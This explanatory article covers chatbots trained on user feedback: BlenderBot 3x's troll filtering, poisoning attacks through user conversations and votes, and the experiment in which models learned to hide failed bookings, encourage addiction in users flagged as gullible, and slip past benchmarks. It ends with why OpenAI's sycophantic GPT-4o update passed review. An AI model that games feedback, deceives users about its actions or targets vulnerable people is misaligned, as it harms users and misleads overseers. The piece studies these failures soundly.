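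Ju and colleagues also tried the filters on 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3. The blended score was better at finding the low-quality messages than a method that judged each message alone. The test covered only what users wrote, so it did not show whether the filter could recognize a dishonest thumbs-up.

### What BlenderBot 3x gained

Meta's researchers retrained the chatbot on data collected from the public and named the result BlenderBot 3x. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported that the public site had produced more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Both versions were far weaker than current assistants, so the results are of historical interest, but few companies have published this much about how a chatbot learned from the public.

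Xu and colleagues estimated that about 30 percent of users were adversarial. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, a cutoff they admitted was fairly arbitrary. In the portion of the data they analyzed, 26 percent of conversations met that cutoff, and 47 percent would meet a 1 percent cutoff. The share also depended on who used the chatbot. The small group of users Meta attracted with advertisements before the launch was much less hostile than the people who came after the press coverage.

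Users who were hostile to the chatbot could still rate its replies honestly. In adversarial conversations, paid workers judged 81 percent of the replies that users liked to be good, compared with 77 percent of unrated replies. The gap was wider in ordinary conversations, at 92 to 85 percent, but likes in adversarial ones still carried some information about quality. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback from adversarial conversations was probably genuine.

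This may be why filtering the ratings helped so little. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to predict whether a reply was good. It agreed with paid workers 80.7 percent of the time. Removing users whose ratings often disagreed with the model's predictions raised this to 82.0 percent. A reward model trained on about 23,000 judgments by paid workers reached 88.8 percent, and adding the clicks that remained after filtering raised that to 89.2 percent. The filter therefore closed only a small part of the gap, although the comparison favors the model trained on paid workers' judgments because similar workers also supplied the test answers.

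The clicks were also a poor training signal on their own. In trials with a smaller version of the chatbot, training directly on users' ratings raised the reward model's score for its replies from 83.3 to 85.1 percent, but made the replies less similar to answers written by experts. Training instead on the reward model's ratings of every reply in the collected conversations raised the score to 90.4 percent and brought the replies closer to the experts' answers. The reward model had itself been trained on users' clicks, paid workers' judgments and safety data.

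It did not make the small chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, its replies were safe 60 percent of the time, slightly less often than before. Xu and colleagues raised the figure above 99 percent by adding examples that taught the chatbot when to change the subject and when not to. So in these trials, the safety gain came from dedicated safety training, and user ratings contributed little.

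For the full-sized BlenderBot 3x, the researchers used the reward model and an improved safety classifier to sort past replies into good and bad. They dropped good replies if the user had sent unsafe messages, in case the chatbot had been playing along with something harmful. They then trained the chatbot to make replies like the remaining good ones more likely and those like the bad ones less likely. They repeated the process twice, using the newest version to generate replies to sort.

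Paid workers judged 94.4 percent of BlenderBot 3x's replies to be good, up from 85.3 percent for BlenderBot 3. The share they considered inappropriate fell from 1.3 to 0.4 percent. Visitors to the public site also liked more of its messages (3.5 percent, up from 2.1) and disliked slightly fewer.

These gains are good evidence that a chatbot can learn from a partly hostile public without getting worse, but weaker evidence that the troll filter helped. Xu and colleagues did not train a full-sized version without the filter, so some or all of the improvement may have come from the paid workers' judgments and the reward model. The paid workers also rated replies only in conversations that had been safe until then, so the fall in inappropriate replies does not show how well BlenderBot 3x responded to trolls.

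### Later studies of malicious users

Two later studies examined what attackers could do to chatbots that learn from users. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) studied chatbots that developers periodically retrain on the users' side of recent conversations. They found that automated accounts posing as users could make such a chatbot abusive toward everyone. The accounts could also make it turn abusive only when certain phrases came up, although high success rates were harder to reach than in similar attacks on classifiers. Chatbots trained to show traits such as empathy were more resistant.

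Weeks and colleagues also tested existing defenses, all of which relied on toxic-language filters, and found that attackers who adapted to the filters could weaken the defenses considerably. They did not test filters based on a user's whole record. BlenderBot 3x was also less exposed to this kind of attack because it learned from ratings of its own replies rather than imitating its users. When Xu and colleagues added all the users' messages to the training data, the small chatbot got worse.

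Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that when a model is trained on user ratings, a single user can change it for everyone using only prompts and votes. The user could make it favor false claims or insecure code. The effect depended mainly on the number of malicious votes, and adding many more honest ones did little to reduce it. The model's scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only such scores before release could miss the problem.

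The attack was much less reliable when the model answered freely than when it chose between two given answers. In free answers, false facts rarely appeared unless there were very many malicious votes, but insecure code appeared often. Hillel and colleagues used small open models and could not test the safeguards of commercial services, nor did they test a filter like Ju's. Such a filter might catch one account that keeps voting for claims the model considers false, but it would have less evidence if the attacker's other votes looked normal.

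### Sincere votes for flattery

Even a filter that caught every malicious user would keep the votes of sincere users who like flattery. If enough people share their taste, the model that checks the votes will learn it too, and Ju's method would then rate their votes as trustworthy. It might even rate a user who keeps marking flattery down as less trustworthy, because that user's votes disagree with the model's predictions. Neither Ju and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested this, but it would resemble the failure with gaslight trolls, in which the filter could not detect an error that all the relevant labels shared.

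Meta later ran into a similar problem with ordinary users. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting hearts sometimes penalized the assistant for refusing a request, even when it was right to refuse, because users seldom react well to refusals. Filtering these examples from the training data helped only marginally, so they kept most of the data and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. That reward targeted unsafe answers, so it would not penalize flattery that was safe.

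## An experiment that trained models on simulated thumbs-up clicks

In November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested how much harmful behavior a model could learn from sincere users' votes (*Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They trained a chat model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users who liked harmful answers. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging addictions and inventing bookings. When only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give harmful replies to those users and treat everyone else normally.

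### Four settings

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had safety-trained before releasing it in April 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations on 28 topics, and no situation came up twice in a run. Other language models played the users and rated each reply.

| Setting | The user's situation | What tended to earn high ratings |
|---|---|---|
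| Therapy-talk | Struggles with a problem such as drinking, gambling or anger, and is drawn to giving in | Support for giving in |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails | Replies that left out the failure |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to do something risky, such as smoking or skipping medication | Replies after the user had taken the risk and enjoyed it |
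| Political-questions | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Strong agreement |

In booking-assistance, only the model received the tool's error message, which ended with a warning, such as not to provide false information. In action-advice, another model estimated how likely the user was to take the risk after reading the advice, and a random draw weighted by that estimate decided whether they did. Advice that made the risk sound appealing therefore also made high ratings later in the conversation more likely.

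### How KTO uses a single click

Many preference-training methods learn from choices between two responses, but a user who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced the method in *KTO* (2024), and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train models that write code.

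*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the calculation. For each labeled response, KTO computes

r = log(p_new / p_ref)

where p_new is the probability that the model in training would write that response, and p_ref is the probability for a fixed reference copy of the model. The response then gets a value:

good response: σ(β(r − z))

bad response: σ(β(z − r))

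Here z is a baseline for how far the model has moved from the copy overall, β sets how sharply the value responds, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The full version also has weights that make good or bad examples count for more. Training raises these values, so good responses become more likely and bad ones less likely.

If training makes each word of a 200-word good response 5 percent more likely, the response's value rises from 0.50 to 0.73, with β at 0.1, as in the experiment, and z at 0. A second 5 percent increase per word raises the value only to 0.88, because the curve flattens. The calculation does not account for whether the user was right to like the response.

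### One round of training

Each round started with 160 new situations for each topic. The current model held one conversation of one or two exchanges from each situation. The simulated user rated the replies from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by probability, so an even chance of a 7 or an 8 counted as 7.5.

The researchers then ranked the conversations. The top sixteenth became thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth became thumbs-down examples, or ten of each for every 160, and the rest were not used in training. They used this indirect method because the simulated users were very bad at following instructions to click only occasionally. The researchers then trained the model with one pass of KTO over the labeled examples and used the new model for the next round of conversations.

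The researchers kept training until the ratings stopped rising. For most comparisons, they used the checkpoint, or saved version of the model, with the highest ratings, because a developer would probably choose the same one.

### What the model learned, and how fast

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all cases, apart from some bad advice in action-advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. According to ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, it eventually occurred in 100 percent of therapy-talk conversations on the most dangerous topics.

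This took very little data, as each round supplied 20 labeled conversations per topic and five rounds would supply only 100. The ranking may explain some of the speed. Even if every reply in a round was responsible, the ten that users liked best still counted as thumbs-up examples, and those probably pushed back least. The next round then started from a slightly more indulgent model.

In therapy-talk, a chef who had given up heroin after an overdose asked about using it once more before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called this a great idea. It told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that it was reasonable to take medication from work and sell it, and advised her on how to avoid getting caught. In political-questions, a user asked whether real change sometimes requires violence, and the model agreed and praised Stalin.

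In the booking-assistance task, the model often claimed that a failed booking had gone through. At other times it tried to talk the user out of booking, or acted as if it had never attempted the booking. Like Kongsilp's simulated customers, these users rewarded failures they could not see.

In action-advice, the model learned to leave out risks. When a transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip one dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, the model answered that it probably wouldn't matter much. The patient skipped the dose and reported feeling wonderful, and the model congratulated them.

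Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming", a form of reward hacking in which a model gets a high score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The behavior sometimes carried over to new settings. For example, a model trained only on action-advice also lied consistently about bookings.

The increase in harm does not seem to have been specific to Llama or KTO. It also occurred in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler method that only trained the model to imitate its best-rated conversations led to similar results more slowly.

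### When only 2 percent of users reward harm

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded harmful replies. That assumption is reasonable for bookings, but many people in a therapy-like conversation would value an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users in the therapy-like conversations into two groups. Susceptible users rated encouragement highly, and the rest gave high ratings to replies that were kind but set limits.

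The model also received notes about each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot's advice, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while responding appropriately to the rest.

The researchers tested the trained model with two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. The versions differed only in the notes on his character, which described him as independent in one and gullible in the other. The model urged the independent man to explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible man to shout more often.

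Some invented ratings show why training leads here. Suppose a susceptible user rates encouragement 9 and an honest reply 4, while anyone else rates encouragement 2 and an honest reply 8. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, the average ratings are:

| How the model behaves | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7.92 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouraging with susceptible users, honest with the rest | 8.02 |

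Targeting susceptible users raises the average rating by only a tenth of a point, but it doesn't lower ratings from other users, so training for higher ratings will tend to favor it. A developer who watched the average would see a small improvement. A random sample of 100 conversations would be expected to include about two with susceptible users, and there is a 13 percent chance it would include none.

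The share of susceptible users made almost no difference to how the model treated them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the researchers suggest that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data. If so, a large service could have enough susceptible users for a model to learn from, even if they were a tiny minority.

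The model learned to target susceptible users even without notes about their gullibility. In one follow-up, the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the susceptible users even faster. In harder versions, the two groups' opening messages were similar or identical, so the model had to rely partly or entirely on a second exchange. It then responded harmfully to 75 percent of susceptible users and 20 percent of the others.

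However, these follow-ups used equal numbers of both groups, which makes a wrong guess less likely. With the invented ratings above, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the chance that a user is susceptible exceeds about 55 percent. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a clue would have to be about 59 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance to 55 percent. The notes in the main experiment were that clear, but a vague hint in a message would not be. The 2 percent result is therefore most worrying for assistants that remember a lot about their users.

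### Why standard benchmarks missed it

Williams and colleagues ran three standard offline evaluations on the trained models, using fixed sets of prompts and no real users. Two came from a 2023 study of sycophancy by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. One measures how much a model's quiz answers change when the user suggests an answer. The other measures how much its feedback on a poem, argument or math solution changes when the user claims to have written it, or to like or dislike it. The third evaluation, RealToxicityPrompts, has the model complete each sentence 25 times and measures how often at least one completion is toxic.

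The table gives the scores from the 2025 ICLR conference version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Higher scores are worse.

| Model | Quiz answers | Feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2 percent susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
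| Therapy-talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

When all users rewarded harm, training on therapy-talk and political-questions raised two of the three scores somewhat. The model that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as before training. The model that gave risky advice scored slightly better, as did the model that targeted 2 percent of users.

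Benchmark prompts contain no notes about a gullible user, so they do not trigger the targeted behavior, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not help. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, although nobody planted this one. They asked one trained model about trying methamphetamine for the first time, and it strongly advised against doing so. It recommended the drug after they added two lines describing the user as dependent on the chatbot.

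OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy when it approved the April 2025 update. Such a test might still have missed the problem, and it would have been more likely to catch flattery that affected everyone than harm aimed at a few users.

A better check would use conversations like the ones in training, including the users' notes. Usually only the developer can do this, because outsiders do not have those conversations. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested running safety tests with each user's stored memory. One of the researchers replied that this would be affordable and would probably catch some of the harmful behavior, but not all of it.

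The model's written reasoning was also a poor safeguard. When the researchers told a trained model to think through its answer first, it almost always found a reason why the harmful advice was good for the user. In an extreme made-up case, thousands of doctors were certain that a drug would kill the user, yet the model advised against it in only one of 20 attempts. The training had rewarded only the final replies.

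### Safety data and filters

The researchers then tried to make training on user ratings safer, first by mixing in responses labeled good or bad from two public safety datasets. This did little to reduce the harm, even when these responses made up 75 percent of the training data. But it improved the benchmark scores, as the table shows for therapy-talk, so a developer could easily have thought the problem was solved.

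Safety training had worked much better for the small version of BlenderBot 3x, possibly because the training examples were closer to the conversations that caused problems. General safety data may contain few examples of people who describe an addiction and ask for permission to give in to it.

The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. For the judging, Williams and colleagues tried a simple instruction, a set of written principles, and a stricter five-point scale. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

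In booking-assistance, filtering mostly changed the form of the deception. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and started steering users away from booking. For instance, one user wanted a film festival pass but was a little worried about reading subtitles. After the tool failed, the filtered model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error. The judge's input included the error, and its instructions listed hiding one as an example of deception, but it still let many such replies through. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole because the incentive remains after each fix.

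The filter failed differently in therapy-talk and political-questions. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. The researchers suspect that the model extrapolated: if users consistently prefer the slightly more indulgent of two acceptable replies, training may make the model more indulgent than anything in the data. If the researchers are right, removing every harmful example would not be enough to prevent harmful replies.

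### What simulated users can and cannot show

An obvious objection is that the researchers built the result into the experiment. They told the simulated users what to like, made the booking tool fail every time, and arranged for risky choices to turn out well. Real people are less consistent, and most never click a feedback button.

Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the setup were unrealistic and that it cannot show how often such behavior would occur in practice. They reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of users reward harmful answers. Users may do so because they like validation, because they may rate a reply before its consequences appear, or because they often cannot see what an assistant has done. Williams and colleagues also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known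 to train on user feedback, although they do not show that the training was responsible.

This is a good answer to the claim that the behavior could never arise, but it does not show whether real clicks are frequent and consistent enough to teach it. Williams and colleagues decided against an experiment on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) had a similar constraint and used simulated participants alongside real ones, partly because models could then behave more adversarially than was acceptable with people.

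Evidence from real users has since made the assumption about ratings more plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgments and decisions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received thumbs-up at a higher rate than average. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which is well below 2 percent but would still mean many conversations on a popular service. The study did not train a model on these ratings, and a vulnerable user does not necessarily reward harmful replies.

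Other recent work has tested whether newer models take advantage of vulnerable users. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's assistant and told them to steer customers toward an option the model did not otherwise recommend. Fourteen followed the instructions, and 12 used a customer's distress or money troubles as a reason to accept. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1 percent of replies. The study shows that many of these models can use a disclosed weakness when they have a goal that favors it. It does not show that feedback training would teach them to do so, because the models were instructed to steer customers.

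Jiang and colleagues also found that language models without special training were poor at recognizing this kind of manipulation. Their average accuracy was at most 62 percent, which supports Williams and colleagues' finding that an off-the-shelf judge can miss subtle steering. Detectors trained for the task reached 79 percent, so better filters seem possible.

More realistic simulations may help too. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 516 psychotherapy cases to model how psychological factors interact to shape a user's replies. Mental-health professionals and trainees gave its simulated users the highest average ratings for authenticity, and the simulations revealed safety failures in long conversations with vulnerable users. Repeating the thumbs-up experiment with simulated users like these would be a stronger test.

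The original models are more than two years old and far weaker than current assistants. A stronger model might retain its safety training better, but it might also be better at identifying susceptible users. The training was also unusual because users' ratings were the only reward, so nothing penalized a harmful reply that the user rated highly.

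## How the April 2025 GPT-4o update was trained and why it passed review

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is a more realistic case than the thumbs-up experiment because OpenAI combined users' ratings with other rewards and then ran several checks on the result. Even so, OpenAI later admitted that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

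OpenAI thinks a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other changes, weakened an older reward that had limited sycophancy. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not published its evidence. During the review, only the staff who tried the model by hand noticed anything wrong, and OpenAI released the model anyway because users in a trial had liked it.

### How OpenAI built the update

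OpenAI updates GPT-4o by making small changes to the training process. It tests many of these separately and then combines them in a single model, which it trains with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness.

Engineers made many versions of the April update, each with a slightly different recipe for improving science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tested them with some of its users. The most successful version became known inside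 the company as HH.

Choosing a version this way could increase sycophancy by itself. If users tend to like flattery, the most popular version will probably be one of the more flattering ones, even if the engineers trained them all on the same rewards. This selection is like best-of-N sampling, but with whole models instead of single responses.

OpenAI has named three of the changes in the update, which were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Memory is a ChatGPT feature that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A sensible reason for adding it was that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

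OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' clicks probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company did not explain what the primary signal measures or how fresher data might have contributed.

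### How a new reward can outweigh an old one

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a mediocre short story. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The thumbs signal has weight w, and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w. The totals are:

honest reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.8 − 0.5w

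flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two are equal when w is 0.25. Above that, the flattering reply wins.

| Weight on thumbs (w) | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

At a thumbs weight of 0.3, the primary signal still has 70 percent of the weight and scores the honest reply higher. The other reply gets the higher combined score because the thumbs signal separates the two replies by 0.6, while the primary signal separates them by only 0.2.

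Training can amplify a lead as small as 0.04. Suppose the model flatters users 20 percent of the time before training. In the idealized formula that Shapira and colleagues analyzed, with these totals as the reward and a training strength β of 20, a thumbs weight of 0.1 reduces that rate to about 2 percent, while a weight of 0.3 increases it to about 36 percent.

The same example shows how changes that look harmless separately could cause trouble together. With a thumbs weight of 0.2, the honest reply still scores higher. Then suppose better memory lets the model mention the user's earlier stories in the flattering reply, which makes that reply seem more relevant and raises its primary score from 0.6 to 0.7.

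| | No thumbs signal | Thumbs weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old memory | Honest reply leads, 0.80 to 0.60 | Honest reply leads, 0.70 to 0.66 |
| Better memory | Honest reply leads, 0.80 to 0.70 | Flattering reply leads, 0.74 to 0.70 |

Engineers who tested either change alone would have found that the model still tended to answer honestly. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten changes can combine in 1,024 ways. It takes less work to test the merged model for faults that its rewards might reinforce.

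### The evidence for OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change may have played a part. It has not published the weights or, as far as outsiders know, a comparison of models trained with and without each change, which would be the most direct test.

An earlier explanation from inside the company was wrong, which is some reason for caution. OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin first attributed the flattery to the system message, a set of instructions the model receives before a conversation. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, pointed to a line in the old instructions about matching the user's "vibe". Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, described the same line but suspected a deeper cause. OpenAI later confirmed that the line was not the cause,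 and according to Willison, other observers said it had been there for much longer.

OpenAI's two posts about the incident also differ on whether it had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training before. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned the clicks as something it uses to teach its models. In the second, it described them as an additional reward signal introduced in the April update. After reading the second post, Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used the clicks this way, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

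Both statements could be true. OpenAI may have used clicks earlier to choose examples for fine-tuning, and made them a reward only in April. Or it may already have had one reward based on clicks and then added another. The difference matters because if clicks had already been a reward without causing serious problems, the mistake would be in how much weight OpenAI gave them.

That is closer to what Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. They wrote that teams at OpenAI examined HH's ingredients and found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This account is more definite than OpenAI's second post and gives one cause instead of a combination. It could reflect later findings inside the company or be a simplification. OpenAI (2025) gave a similar account in a July podcast, saying that training a model to earn more thumbs-ups can make it sycophantic "if balanced incorrectly".

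Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats OpenAI's explanation as settled and calls the incident reward hacking, on the grounds that the system learned to please customers immediately instead of helping them. The label fits if that explanation is correct.

ChatGPT was already sycophantic before the April changes, so those changes need to account only for an increase. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Those updates included GG, the late March version that HH replaced. The existing tendency would have made the increase easier, because in Shapira and colleagues' formula, a modest reward for flattery has little effect on a model that almost never flatters.

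OpenAI has since provided better evidence in another case. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's newer models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without those words. One reward signal stood out, which OpenAI had designed to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. It tended to give higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins.

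OpenAI could run the same audit for flattery by collecting flattering and frank responses to the same prompts and publishing how often each April reward scored the flattering one higher. The goblin investigation suggests another possible cause. The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI thinks this was partly because it fine-tuned models on earlier models' responses. OpenAI also uses such responses in GPT-4o's updates, so some of HH's flattery could have come from its predecessors.

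Without OpenAI's data, the best available test is whether the suspected causes increase sycophancy elsewhere. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three collections of human preferences. The one most similar to ChatGPT's user feedback was Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare two responses to their own prompts. They preferred the more agreeable response in 28 percent of cases and the less agreeable one in 20 percent, and in the rest the two were equally agreeable. The gap between the first two shares grew from about 9 to 23 percentage points when users made moral or interpersonal claims that an automated grader considered invalid.

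This fits OpenAI's explanation fairly well. The overall preference for agreement was weak, so a thumbs signal could look useful on average while favoring agreement in the personal conversations where it does the most harm. But in another collection, whose annotators came from five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these preferences, so they did not show how much sycophancy such training would cause.

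They did test the effect of memory, by placing a short profile of the user directly before a question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model related to the one updated in April. The profiles described invented people and the questions were designed to tempt the models to agree, so these figures are not estimates of the effect in ordinary use.

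*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead. The researchers had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then gave five models information from those conversations and asked them for personal advice. Memory profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. So OpenAI was probably right not to claim that memory always makes sycophancy worse. But both studies gave user information to finished models, so neither tested the effect of changing how a model learns to use memory.

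The thumbs signal probably contributed to the drift, since all of OpenAI's accounts of it mention user feedback and the mechanism is well understood. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drift the signal caused, or whether giving it less weight would have prevented the drift.

### What the checks measured

Even if a reward favors flattery, the developer can catch the problem before release by testing the finished model properly. OpenAI described four main kinds of checks.

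| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs clicks, side-by-side choices and usage among a small group of users | Users liked it |
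| Spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some thought it slightly off |

### Offline evaluations and the missing sycophancy test

Offline evaluations gave OpenAI a quick estimate of how useful a model was. They included tests of behavior and personality, and the results of these also looked good. But a model can be friendly, clear and good at math while praising everything its users write. None of the tests OpenAI required before release specifically tracked sycophancy.

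OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made that work part of the release process. Its Model Spec, the published guidelines for how its models should behave, contained the instruction "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law noted, but OpenAI had no test of whether a new model followed it.

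Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that this astounded some experts, because OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. The well-known test sets from that year consist of questions in which a user expresses a view, for example on politics or philosophy. The evaluator counts how often the model's answer matches that view.

Tests like these can detect large differences. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran one of the 2022 sets on a single model with different instructions. The model agreed with users 55 percent of the time when its instructions emphasized accuracy, 72 percent with no special instructions, and 90 percent when it was told to put agreement first. Since the model agreed so often even without special instructions, a developer would learn more by comparing a new version with the old one than by setting a fixed pass mark.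 With 500 questions, a rise from 70 to 80 percent would be too large to dismiss as chance.

It is less clear that this test would have caught HH, because a model can start praising bad business ideas without becoming more likely to adopt a user's view on a philosophical question. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised this problem soon after the incident. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, he argued that the company should definitely have tested for sycophancy, but he also asked what the tests would have shown.

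The feedback test that Sharma, Tong and colleagues published in 2023 would have come closer to measuring what users complained about. But it would miss a model that overpraised everyone equally, because it looks for changes in the feedback. To catch that, evaluators would also need to test the model on work whose quality they already knew.

The tests may also have lacked information about users, as the benchmarks in the thumbs-up experiment did. OpenAI has not published its offline prompts, so it is unclear whether they included stored memories or long conversations. If they did not, Jain and colleagues' results suggest that the tests could have underestimated how agreeable the model would be with people it had information about.

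### Why the safety evaluations did not help

The safety evaluations could block a release, but OpenAI had designed most of them around people who try to misuse a model. The April update put sincere users at risk by giving them too much encouragement when they asked for advice. The evaluations did include questions about suicide and health, but a model might answer those well when asked directly and still validate a bad decision that comes up during a friendly conversation.

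OpenAI also tested for hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) and deception (false statements that it uses to mislead), but mostly to track progress rather than to stop a release. For models that might be more capable than any before them, or for risky new kinds of products, it added checks for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behavior. OpenAI did not say whether the April update went through this extra testing. It expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it may have thought the extra testing unnecessary.

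In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, the statistics blogger Jessica (2025) thought it naive to separate personality from safety in this way, since people already knew that language models could persuade users of false things. She acknowledged that the effects of a change in tone are harder to predict than those of giving someone dangerous information. That difficulty is a fair excuse for not knowing how much harm flattery would do, but a weaker one for not measuring flattery, which OpenAI had already told its models to avoid.

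### Why the A/B test favored the update

After a model passed the earlier checks, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version. HH did very well. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users liked its answers better and were more likely to return each day.

The A/B test result persuaded OpenAI to release the update, but it was weaker evidence than it seemed. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. If the model had learned to earn better ratings through flattery, the test would have counted the flattery as an improvement. Side-by-side choices could have had the same bias, because they also record what people like.

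*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) supports this concern with experiments on users. People rated the quality of sycophantic responses about 0.4 points higher, and their likelihood of using the AI again about 0.5 points higher. They also became more convinced they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship with the other person. An A/B test like OpenAI's could have detected the first two effects but would have missed the others, which happen outside the app.

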